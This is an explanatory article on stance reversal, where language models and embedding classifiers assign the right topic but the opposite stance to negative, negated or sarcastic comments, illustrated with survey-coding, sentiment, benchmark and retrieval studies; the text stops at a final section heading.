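# Right topic, wrong stance: why language models misread negative comments when they classify text

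## Topic, sentiment and stance: how a model labels a comment

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. Survey researchers long did this by hand, reading each answer to an open question and writing a code next to it. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now do much of this work on survey answers, reviews, party platforms and social media posts. They are useful to universities, where a course can produce hundreds of free-text comments in a term. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, observe that the head of a programme reads only a tiny fraction of them.

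A model that sorts such comments can correctly identify a comment's topic but attribute to the writer the opposite of the view they hold. A complaint that students hardly interacted is then counted as evidence that they cooperated. This error is a stance reversal.

### From comment to label

In an invented example, a student comments at the end of a course, "We were put in groups but hardly anyone talked to each other." The university wants to sort a few hundred comments under four labels: Content, Teacher, Cooperation and Workload. A label is the name of a category that the model may assign. Survey researchers call it a code.

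First, someone writes instructions that describe the task, list the labels and fix the form of the answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends putting these instructions in the system prompt, the text sent with every request, and the comment in the user prompt, which changes each time. Many projects add a codebook, which lists the labels with their definitions, examples and exclusions. The instructions can also include notes on awkward cases. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026), models sorting the titles of US congressional bills by policy topic often filed abortion bills under health, although the codebook places them under civil rights, so the researchers added a note about it.

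Classification is zero-shot when the prompt contains only instructions, and few-shot when it also contains a few texts with their correct labels. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* that these examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Longer prompts do not always help. Gunes and colleagues got most of their gain from the first small addition to a bare list of labels, and further additions sometimes lowered accuracy.

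Next, the software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From these the model computes a list of numbers, h, that represents the whole prompt. For every token tᵢ in its vocabulary it also holds a list of weights, wᵢ. The probability that tᵢ comes next is

P(tᵢ | prompt) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The product wᵢ · h is the token's score, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fang and colleagues compare this to a logistic regression with a very large number of possible outcomes. They also caution that the model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label.

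The last step is to turn these probabilities into a label. The model may write its answer freely, in which case a script searches the answer for a label, but the model can then give an answer that is not on the list. When Böttcher, Dünnebeil and Thurner (2025), in *Applying Generative AI to Analyze Statements from Student Surveys*, gave two models five categories for real student comments, one model invented a sixth, "level of difficulty", for four passages. The alternative is to restrict the output, most simply by giving each label a letter and having the software compare only the scores of those letters. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, gives the rule as applying the formula above to the K permitted letters and taking the one with the highest probability.

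Suppose the comment about the silent groups scores 1 for Content, 0 for Teacher, 4 for Cooperation and 0 for Workload. The exponentials are about 2.7, 1, 54.6 and 1, so Cooperation gets 54.6 / 59.3, or 92 per cent, and the model answers Cooperation. That percentage is a share among the four labels, so it means Cooperation fits far better than the other three. A comment full of praise for the group work could score exactly the same, because the calculation doesn't measure how much cooperation there was.

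Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, score a label of several tokens by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, in some versions with a correction for length. They point out an awkward case in a standard dataset of film reviews, where two of the labels, "very positive" and "very negative", begin with the same token, "very". The choice between these opposites therefore depends entirely on the second token. Restricting the output to the list of labels guarantees a valid answer but not a correct one. The words of a label also seem to help the model. Across eleven models and five datasets, replacing the labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

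One comment may need several labels. Aperstein and Apartsin use a list of twenty aspects of a course, such as workload and peer interaction, and attach a separate sentiment to each aspect a review mentions, because a student can praise one thing and criticise another in the same review. Böttcher and colleagues had the model split each answer into units of meaning and give each unit one category and one sentiment; a human expert counted 217 units in 107 answers. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), the model gave each post one or more of twelve topics, or a thirteenth label for boundary cases, and recorded the stance in a separate field.

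### Three things a comment carries

The topic of a comment is its subject, regardless of the opinion it expresses. Sentiment is the emotional tone of the text (positive, negative or neutral). Stance is the writer's position towards a named target (for, against or neither). Polarity is the direction, positive or negative, of a sentiment, stance or label. Researchers have not always distinguished these terms. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) reviewed 227 papers in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* and found fifteen related concepts whose relationships the field had left unclear.

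The most practical definition of stance is how a person would answer a proposition (Burnham, 2023, *Stance Detection*). In the running example, the proposition is "Students in this course worked together." The student who sat in a silent group would answer no, so their stance is against it.

The comments in the following table are invented, and their topic is always cooperation. The last column gives each comment's stance towards that claim.

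| Comment | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| "I loved how much we helped each other." | positive | for |
| "Our group met on Mondays and shared out the tasks." | neutral | for |
| "I cried when it ended, my group had done everything together." | negative | for |
| "My group was a disaster, we never even met." | negative | against |
| "Each of us did the tasks alone." | neutral | against |
| "Nobody in my group ever wrote to me, which was bliss." | positive | against |
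| "The groups had four members." | neutral | neither |

A system that sorts by topic alone groups all seven comments together. Adding sentiment helps with the first and fourth but misleads on the third and sixth. Sentiment and stance also differ in real data. Burnham gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but opposes Trump. Daffara and colleagues discuss the opposite pattern in a comment that a firearm ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens", which uses fearful, negative wording to support gun ownership.

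In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) tested how well a tweet's sentiment predicts its stance. They had people label 4,163 tweets for stance towards five targets, including atheism and Hillary Clinton, and, in a separate round, for sentiment. They then built an idealised system that was given the human sentiment label of every test tweet and converted it into a stance, using whichever rule worked better for each target (positive means for, or positive means against). They scored it with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of right cases a system finds with the share of its picks that are right. The system averaged 53.1 over the targets, compared with 30.5 for random guessing and 40.1 for always choosing the most common stance. Sentiment therefore helps to predict stance but leaves much of it undetermined, even when every sentiment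 label is correct.

Stance is hard to infer from tone in political tweets. In about a quarter of the tweets against a target, the writer expressed an opinion about someone or something else, such as by praising a rival candidate. Tone may well match stance more closely in course evaluations.

The target needs to be defined as carefully as the label. Mohammad and colleagues note that a tweet in favour of legal abortion is labelled as against if the target is the pro-life movement. The student in the silent group denies that students worked together, and may want more group work next year for that reason. If the target is the proposition "The course should include group work", the same comment might count as for, or as neither for nor against.

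### A subject or a claim

The model has answered Cooperation. Whether it is right depends on what the label means, and the word alone does not settle that.

If Cooperation means "this comment is about cooperation", the answer is correct, because the student wrote about whether people in groups talked. If it means "there was cooperation", the answer is wrong, because the student reported the opposite. In that case the correct output might be none of the four labels, which a model restricted to those four cannot give.

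Confusing topic with stance usually does its damage when the labels are counted. Suppose that 300 students leave one comment each and the model labels 60 of them Cooperation, of which 45 complain that there was none and 15 praise it. It is then true that one student in five commented on cooperation, but false on this evidence that one in five experienced it, because only one in twenty described any. A bar chart with the heading "Cooperation: 20%" could be read either way, and a dean who sees it next to a bar for Workload can't tell which reading is correct. Comparing the model with human coders may not reveal the problem, because coders who treat the label as a subject will also write Cooperation next to the complaints, and agreement will be perfect. Fang and colleagues warn that labelling errors can distort later statistics even when accuracy looks high, but here the distortion can arise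 without any labelling errors. Real coding projects have had the same problem.

Existing label systems differ in whether a label includes a direction. The scheme that Gunes and colleagues used for bill titles has 21 policy topics, and a bill to widen health cover and a bill to cut it would both fall under health. Some labels in the Manifesto dataset, a collection of sentences from party platforms, include a direction, such as WELFARE_POSITIVE. Cooperation falls somewhere between the two. It looks like a subject, but it also names something a course is supposed to achieve, so a high count looks like good news. Teacher does not have this problem, and Workload hardly does. Support, clarity and fairness, which are among Aperstein and Apartsin's twenty aspects, have it fully, but the separate sentiment for each aspect keeps "exam fairness" from counting as a compliment.

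Keeping a label's name and explaining it in the codebook may not be enough. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply the definitions they receive. They shuffled a codebook so that every definition stood under the wrong label, then checked whether the answers followed the shuffled definitions or the original pairing. On news reports of US protests, with eight categories, the answers of the small open model Mistral-7B matched the shuffled definitions in 10.75 per cent of cases and the original pairing in 55.8 per cent. On party platforms, with 49 categories, the figures were 3.2 and 30.3 per cent. Most of the other answers were valid labels that matched neither.

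This test is artificial, since no sensible codebook contradicts its own labels, and larger models may follow definitions more closely. But the result fits a concern that *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had raised for political science, that a model given the full codebook may still rely on the general idea of a concept it learned in training. A codebook entry that limits Cooperation to students who did work together is still worth writing, but the model may not apply it. Changing the label itself is the more direct remedy.

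### How a comment can be negative

The seven comments below, also constructed, all reject the claim that students worked together, but in different ways.

- Explicit negation: "We did not work together."
- A noun that contains the denial: "There was a lack of cooperation in my group."
- A word for a small amount: "Participation in the group work was low."
- Contrast: "The group tasks looked good on paper, but everyone did their part alone."
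- Implication: "I wrote all four chapters of our group report."
- A rhetorical question: "Was I supposed to have a group?"
- Sarcasm: "Wonderful teamwork, I learned my partners' names at the exam."

Negation, meaning words that deny or reverse a statement, covers the first two and partly covers the third. It also includes "never" and "hardly". The running example combines a contrast using "but" with the near-denial "hardly". The comment about the report contains no negative word, so a reader can tell that it means "no" only by knowing that several people should have written the chapters.

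The sarcastic comment has positive wording but a stance against its target. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I just love getting stuck in traffic for hours". Sarcasm is hard for human labellers too, because a person who mocks something may be enjoying it. Mohammad and colleagues gave their labellers a separate option for mockery so that they didn't have to decide whether such a tweet was positive or negative. The researchers later counted those tweets as negative.

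## Documented cases of the right topic with the wrong stance

In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Langer Research tested a language model on coding open-ended survey answers, a task its staff normally do by hand. The firm's report, *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*, quotes several of the model's errors, including stance reversals. The model was Claude Opus 4, then a leading model from Anthropic. The answers came from a 2024 poll on education in Texas, which asked, "What do you think is going well with the public schools in your community?" The question invites praise, but some of the 1,166 respondents used it to complain.

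At Langer Research, two coders normally code every answer separately, then compare their codes and settle each difference. For this question they had ended up with 45 codes, and an answer could receive more than one. The firm used that finished coding as its standard for comparison.

### Two tests on answers about Texas schools

In the first test, the model received a spreadsheet with the question and all the answers, but none of the codes. The prompt asked it to sort the answers into "distinct topical categories", add a column for each category and enter a 1 for every answer that belonged in it. The model created 21 categories, and the researchers checked its coding of the first 500 answers. In 115 of these, the person had no opinion, had skipped the question or had written nothing of substance, and the model left those rows empty. Of the other 385, it coded 212 acceptably and 97 plainly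 wrongly, and left 76 without any code. Those 76 included "There is no violence", a positive answer that contains a "no", and "Good quality teaching", which has no negative word, so negative words are unlikely to be the only reason for the missing codes.

Some answers were put in the wrong category because they shared a word with its name. For example, "Parents seem to care" was coded as "teacher care and dedication". The topic is wrong, but the answer is still correctly counted as praise.

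For other answers, the model's codes captured the topic but lost the stance. One respondent complained that many school board members are "in it for themselves" and pay little attention to what teachers and children need. The model coded this as "leadership/administration", among other codes. The topic is correct, but in a table of things that are going well, the code counts the complaint in favour of school leadership. The human coders had chosen "general negative attitude toward public schools", which records the stance but not the topic. Another respondent wrote that the schools were "Doing a great job educating despite lack of funding", and the model's codes for this included "funding/budget". The respondent supports the schools but objects to the way the state funds them, so the code lists the one thing this person criticised as something that is going well.

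For the second test, the researchers told the model to forget its own codes and gave it the 45 human codes as column headings, without definitions. This time they compared all 1,166 answers. The model's coding differed from the human coding by at least one code in 823 of them (71 per cent). It gave no code to 153 of those 823, although the list included codes for people who had not really answered.

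The second test also produced the clearest reversal. The model coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a general positive attitude to public education, although the list included a code for a general negative attitude, which the human coders had used. The label "leadership/administration" arguably names a subject without indicating a stance, but both attitude codes state a direction.

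It is less clear that the model misunderstood the sentence. In the same test it coded the one-word answer "sports" as "food and nourishment", and "access to meals" as both "sports and extracurricular activities" and "graduation rates". These errors look more like marks placed in the wrong column of a very wide sheet than like misreadings. If the positive and negative attitude codes were next to each other, a slip of one column would produce this reversal. Langer Research did not ask the model to explain its codes, so either explanation could be right.

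The prompts probably account for some of the other errors. The first was a request for topics, so a model that files a complaint about school boards under leadership has followed it. Neither prompt mentioned that some people had answered a positive question with a criticism. The model named one of its own categories "teachers – positive", so the instruction allowed labels to show whether a comment was positive or negative, but it did not require this.

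Langer Research acknowledges that its test covered one product, one complicated question, and the firm's own human coding and prompts. The test also ran through a web interface on an affordable plan that restricted the volume and speed of processing. The firm says that descriptions and examples for each code might have helped. It gives no count of reversals, and many of the 823 mismatches must be surplus codes, because the model gave 1.5 codes per answer and the coders gave 1.2. Other survey firms had better results. According to Langer Research's notes from a 2025 conference of opinion researchers, Samantha Collins of the company ICF and Jake Nelson of the Harris Poll each found agreement of about 75 per cent between AI and manual coding, though Collins's team still saw the model miss tone and sarcasm.

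### Reversals in arguments and discussions

Models also reverse the stance when explicitly asked to classify arguments. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) covers models including Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In 685 cases the models read into a text an argumentative intent that its words did not support, and so reversed its stance. Another 154 errors involved sentences with several negations. In one, the writer argues that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence". A DeepSeek model missed the "not" and concluded that the writer was offering evidence that deterrence had failed.

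More indirect evidence comes from online discussions, where a facilitator keeps a conversation constructive by, for instance, drawing in quiet members or calming a quarrel. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked ten trained people and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, when a facilitator should step in. Each read excerpts of six comments and rated, from 1 to 5, the need for positive reinforcement, for negative reinforcement and for none. "Positive" describes the intervention, not the comment. Positive reinforcement encourages a behaviour, perhaps by thanking someone, and negative reinforcement discourages one, perhaps by asking for an end to insults.

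In 36 of the 721 usable excerpts, nobody agreed with the label that most of the models had chosen. For those 36, the models' labels were 52 per cent Positive, 23 per cent Negative, 19 per cent Both and 6 per cent No, while people's labels were 61 per cent No, 30 per cent Negative, 5 per cent Positive and 4 per cent Both. The researchers picked these excerpts because of the disagreement, so these percentages don't measure how common it is. Over the whole sample, though, the models leaned towards positive reinforcement where people mostly saw no need to intervene.

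Many of the 36 excerpts contain almost nothing to judge, such as greetings or a moderator managing turns, but the models recommended encouragement. The hostile excerpts are more worrying. In a debate on gender roles and childcare, one user answered another with a crude description of pregnancy. All ten people and both Llama models called for negative reinforcement. Both OLMo models and the larger Qwen model chose Positive, and the smaller Qwen model chose Both. The researchers suspect that models respond to the exchange of arguments and overlook the hostility in it.

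If that is right, the models recognised the debate but missed how the people in it treated each other. This is close to a stance reversal but does not quite meet the definition, because the label concerns what a facilitator should do, and encouragement can be a defensible response to a quarrel. The familiar meaning of "positive" may also have misled the models, since Mishra and colleagues found that small models often follow a label's familiar meaning over the definition in the prompt. All six models were also older ones, from 2024 or early 2025.

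### Errors in the negative direction

In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) found that models leaned towards the negative, the opposite of what the Texas survey and the discussion study might suggest. They collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the uprising in Bangladesh in July and August 2024, and native Bangla speakers labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. These are sentiment labels, but they are close to stance labels because the guidelines define positive as support, approval, hope or solidarity towards the event or person in the post above the comment.

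The detailed error count is for BanglaBERT, a smaller language model that the researchers had trained on the labelled comments. It made 2,789 errors. The most common was labelling a neutral comment negative, which happened 895 times, while only 356 neutral comments were labelled positive. In 531 cases, 19 per cent of the errors, the model labelled a positive comment negative or a negative comment positive. The remaining 1,007 errors were positive or negative comments labelled neutral. The model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.977, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of them.

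The study gives no such count for its fifteen prompted language models, but the researchers inspected errors by hand. They again found neutral comments labelled negative, and they found missed sarcasm. In one example, a headline quotes the prime minister saying that a peon from her household now owned four billion taka, and a reader comments, "Ah, what a matter of pride!" Google's small open model Gemma-4B, working zero-shot, followed the literal wording and labelled this positive. The same model labelled a prayer for everyone's protection negative. The researchers think it did so because the post above the prayer reported deaths in a flood.

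Alim and colleagues trace the classifier's negative lean to its training data. Almost half of the comments were negative, and one theme, covering party politics, the government and job quotas, made up 56 per cent of the collection and was negative on balance. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat political vocabulary as a sign of negativity. This explanation does not apply to the prompted models, which were not trained on these labels.

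However, prompted models can make a similar error. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for German TikTok comments on immigration. Agreement was lowest on themes such as border control and the welfare state. There, models labeled comments "anti-immigrant" because they combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, even when the writer was attacking a policy or an institution rather than immigrants.

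The direction of the error can also depend on the model. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures* compared how two people and two AI systems classified the same 1,299 comments on videos. The people called 9 and 11 per cent of them negative, Claude 7 per cent and ChatGPT 23 per cent. The two people agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the two systems. Anyone using only ChatGPT would have reported at least twice as many negative comments as either person found.

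### Near-perfect scores on praise, critique and sarcasm

In contrast to these cases, cheap models rarely make mistakes on ContentBench, a benchmark introduced in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026). Its first part consists of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. Models must give each post one of five labels: genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral query or procedural statement. Half of the posts are spread evenly over the five labels. The other half are all sarcastic, and Haman kept only those that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had labelled wrongly.

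He tested 59 models in September 2025 with the same short prompt. The ten best agreed with the reference labels on 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the posts, and some could label 50,000 posts for less than two dollars. Several of the ten recognised every post in the sarcastic half. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.6 per cent on the balanced half, so studies that used it are a poor guide to what later models can do.

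On average, however, the 59 models found only 52 per cent of the sarcastic critiques in the balanced half, compared with 93 to 96 per cent of the posts in each of the other four categories. Haman prints two of the posts that models misclassified. In one, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a trial of mindfulness exercises that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm. The other 48 labelled the post genuine praise, which reverses the stance but leaves the topic, the paper, unchanged.

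Model size and generation matter a great deal. Of the 500 posts in the sarcastic half, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all, GPT-5 Mini 99 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, 4.6 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the prompted models on the Bangladeshi comments, identified about a quarter. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smaller Qwen model in the facilitation study, identified none. Some of the failures in the Bangladeshi and facilitation studies may therefore reflect the models chosen more than language models in general.

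The high scores also partly reflect how Haman built the benchmark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way. He checked the final labels himself, but no team of human coders labelled the posts independently. He therefore describes the scores as agreement on clearly classifiable posts, not as proof that models match trained coders.

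### What differs between the tasks

| Material | What the labeller chose from | Reference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on Texas schools | 45 code names, several allowed | two coders who settled their differences | criticism coded by topic or as approval |
| Excerpts from discussions | three kinds of intervention, each rated 1 to 5 | ten people, with no attempt at consensus | encouragement where people wanted none |
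| Comments on the uprising in Bangladesh | positive, neutral, negative | two annotators, with a senior person for disputes | neutral labelled negative |
| Invented posts about research | five labels with a definition each | three models that all agreed | sarcasm labelled praise, by weaker models |

The headline figures from Langer Research and ContentBench are not on the same scale. Langer Research counted an answer as a mismatch if any one of the 45 codes differed. A model that decided on each code independently and agreed with the coders 97.3 per cent of the time would match them on all 45 codes in 0.973⁴⁵, or 29 per cent, of the answers, which is the share that Langer Research's model did match. But an empty spreadsheet would also have agreed with the coders on 97.3 per cent of the codes (43.8 out of 45), because they gave each answer only about 1.2 codes on average. In ContentBench, the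 model chooses one of five categories, so guessing would score 20 per cent on the balanced half, and a score of 97 per cent shows that the model can tell the categories apart.

The labels also differ. Each evaluative label in ContentBench includes a direction, so choosing "genuine praise" classifies the writer's opinion, whereas entering a 1 under "leadership/administration" records only the topic. The ContentBench prompt also alerts the model to sarcasm by defining sarcastic critique as positive wording that expresses criticism.

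The material may also set expectations that push errors in one direction. The Texas question presupposes that something is going well, and the model mistook criticism for approval. Negative comments were the largest group in the Bangladeshi collection, and neutral comments were misread as negative. This pattern across two studies is plausible but untested. The breast reduction comments suggest it isn't the full explanation, because two systems classified the same comments and erred in opposite directions.

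Model weakness can't explain the Texas result. Claude Opus 4.1, a later version of the model that Langer Research used, was one of three models that set the reference labels for ContentBench. On the balanced half, all three agreed on 500 of 518 candidate posts. They labeled one short post at a time, using five defined labels. In Texas, the earlier version had to fill in a sheet with more than a thousand rows and dozens of undefined columns. I suspect most of the gap comes from this set-up.

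## Why a shared topic makes a text and a label look alike

In the Texas pilot, the answer "Parents seem to care" ended up under "teacher care and dedication", apparently because the two share a word. Such a decision is hard to trace inside a large language model. Older classifiers that need less computing power compare the text with each label directly, so we can work out the influence of a shared topic by hand.

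### Choosing the nearest label

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. To classify with embeddings, a model converts each label into such a list, does the same for the comment, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The comment receives the label with the highest cosine.

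Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning on its own. The invented example below uses only three. The first measures how much the text is about people working together, the second measures how much it is about the amount of work, and the third shows whether it affirms (plus) or denies (minus). Cooperation has the list (6, 0, 1) and Workload has (1, 6, 0).

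| Comment | Its list | Cosine with Cooperation | Cosine with Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We worked together." | (5, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| "We did not work together." | (5, 1, −1) | 0.92 | 0.35 |

For the second comment, the numerator is 30 + 0 − 1 = 29, the product of the lengths is 31.6, and the cosine is 0.92. The "not" changes the embedding, but it lowers the cosine by only 0.06, and both comments get the label Cooperation.

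Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, give a general form of this calculation. They split each embedding into a part c, which carries what the researcher wants to measure, and a part z, which carries everything else, such as topic and style:

cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

When the topic part of an embedding, z, is much longer than the stance part, c, a high cosine mostly means that the text and the label share a topic. In the invented example, topic adds 30 to the sum and denial subtracts 1. The paper's example is scientific novelty, but the formula fits stance equally well. Real embeddings also mix c and z, so a researcher cannot simply remove the topic.

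Strengthening the denial would not fix the error either. If the third number were 5 instead of 1 in both comments and in the Cooperation label, the complaint's cosine with Cooperation would fall to 0.09. The rule would then label it Workload, with a cosine of 0.25, which is also wrong. The rule always returns the nearest label, and neither of these labels describes a lack of cooperation.

### Why opposites lie close together

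Embedding models learn what words mean largely from the words around them. "Good", "bad", "excellent" and "useless" all fit into "the group work was ___", so a model gives them similar representations. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the models' weakness with negation and antonyms to this way of learning. The paper reports that MPNet, a widely used embedding model, places "Global warming is a hoax" closer to "Global warming is real" (cosine 0.81) than it places "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

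The data researchers use to judge embeddings also favour topic. On the usual scale of sentence similarity, a pair scores 0 if its sentences are on different topics, more if they share a topic, and more still if they share details. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) argues that this scale hardly considers negation. Cao negated sentences from a standard collection by adding or removing "not", then compared each original sentence with its negation and with its partner in the collection. When people had rated the partner as nearly unrelated, the sentence was closer to its negation in 99 per cent of cases. This is not an error in itself, because a sentence and its negation share a topic. But even when the partner was a near-paraphrase, the negation was closer in about 23 per cent of cases.

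Wording explains part of this. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, while a paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. "We worked together in our group" and "We never worked together in our group" share six of their seven distinct words. "Everyone on the team helped out" shares no words with either. A measure that responds to wording will therefore place the first sentence closer to its contradiction than to its paraphrase.

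Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that relies on such a measure. One product was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it raised an alarm whenever the cosine between the two fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm on any of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. The software raised no alarm on the 15 faithful rewrites either, so no rewrite in the test fell below the cut-off.

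Frias then controlled for word overlap by writing reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same number of words with the original, and measured the probability that a paraphrase scores higher than a reversal, where 0.5 is chance. The two best of nine embedding set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90, while the product's own model stayed around chance in the wider test. So some embeddings do capture the difference between yes and no, even though wording usually obscures it. The test is small, with ten pairs in each condition and labels from one person.

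When similarity depends mostly on wording, the complaint "There was a lack of cooperation" could match the label Cooperation better than the praise "we all helped each other" does, because only the complaint contains the label's name. None of these studies tested single-word labels, though.

### Tests with questions and passages

Search engines face a similar problem, because they must find the passage that answers a question, not just one on the same subject. The benchmark *NevIR* (2023) tests this with pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation, such as a locked box and an unlocked one. Each pair comes with two questions, one answered by each passage. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A system that ignores negation ranks the same passage first both times, so it gets one question wrong and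 scores zero.

In 2023, every type of search model scored below chance on the NevIR test except models that read the question and passage together, which scored only slightly above it. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added newer models in *Reproducing NevIR*.

| How the system compares question and passage | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A separate embedding for each | 6.5% | 39.0% |
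| A specialised ranking model reads both together | 24.9% | 65.2% |
| A prompted language model puts the passages in order | 11.4% | 77.3% |

People score 100 per cent. Most of the separate embeddings scored below 25 per cent, including OpenAI's larger embedding model at 22.6. The range in the last row mainly reflects model size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored lowest, GPT-4o reached 70.1 per cent, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored highest. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9 per cent but lowered the much smaller Mistral-7B's from 46.3 to 39.0.

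*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) sorted NevIR pairs by type of negation and found that the models handled a plain "not" better than implied negation or negative prefixes such as "un-".

Current embeddings still have this problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (October 2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues had a language model edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". The researchers made about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents and compared the scores that search systems gave each version. Two recent embedding models, from Qwen and Jina, scored the original higher in 56 and 52 per cent of pairs, and the scores hardly differed.

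Keyword search, which mostly counts shared words, preferred the original in 69 per cent of pairs, and in 84 per cent when the edit was tiny. This is more likely because the edit removed words that were also in the search query than because keyword search handles negation better, since a simple keyword method scored 2 per cent on NevIR. The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged 90 per cent of the negated claims to be real contradictions, the other 78 per cent.

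In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed NevIR passages with other results from a realistic search. A combination of embedding and keyword scores put both passages of a pair in the right order 10.8 per cent of the time. When the language model Qwen3-14B read each question with each of the top 20 passages and graded the match, the figure rose to 59 per cent. These numbers are not comparable with the table above, because the researchers used the earlier search scores to break ties between equal grades and counted only pairs that the search had found.

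The grading scale ran from 0 to 4 and reserved grade 1 for passages that contradict or misattribute what the question requires. Even so, Qwen gave both passages of a pair the same grade for 27 per cent of the questions. This was usually the top grade, meaning that Qwen judged two passages with opposite meanings to both fully satisfy the question.

Developers can train embeddings to handle negation better, but performance on other tasks may drop. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to move each sentence towards versions such as "I will probably go to school" and away from those such as "I will not go to school". MPNet's NevIR score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 per cent, and the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The average over 56 general tasks dropped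 slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger loss in retrieval. Classification improved, especially on sentiment datasets.

Cao re-weighted the numbers in a model's embeddings without changing the model. For each sentence with a paraphrase and a negation, the method calculates how much each position in the embedding helps place the paraphrase closer to the sentence than the negation. It averages this over the examples and gives the helpful positions more weight. With 200 examples, eight embedding models improved from 59 to 74 per cent on a difficult test with three options, where guessing gives 33. This improvement from so little data suggests that the embeddings already contained much of the information, with too little weight.

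### Checking whether the text implies the label

A different approach treats classification as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) turned each label into a statement, such as "this text is about sports" or "this text expresses anger". A model trained on entailment data then predicts whether the comment implies each statement and picks the label with the most support. The model processes the comment and the statement together, so a "not" in one can affect how it interprets the other.

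Yin and colleagues worded each topic label as a statement that the text is about that topic, so even a perfect entailment model would put complaints and praise in the same category. They also reduced the training data to two classes, entailment and everything else, so a comment that contradicts the label falls into the same class as an unrelated one.

Entailment models may also predict that a text implies a statement because most of the statement's words occur in the text. "Nobody believes that the students worked together" contains every word of "the students worked together" but does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues described this weakness in 2019. Frias recounts related findings from the same period. Models misclassified sentences that shared many words as paraphrases until they were trained on counterexamples, and the standard entailment datasets contained so little negation that a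 model could ignore negation and still score well.

Because of this shortcut, entailment models may not fix the problem with embeddings. When Frias replaced cosine similarity with an entailment model, the model scored 0.83 at separating faithful from unfaithful rewrites on the texts used during development, but 0.53, barely better than chance, on texts from a separate writing session.

Entailment models have also fallen behind on general classification. *BTZSC* compared 38 models on 22 datasets and found that entailment models stopped improving as they grew. The best ranking model averaged an F-score of 72 out of 100. Prompted language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 67 and did best on topics. Half of the datasets cover topics and none of the categories is stance, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still assign the opposite stance to many comments.

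### What changes when a model reads the comment with the codebook

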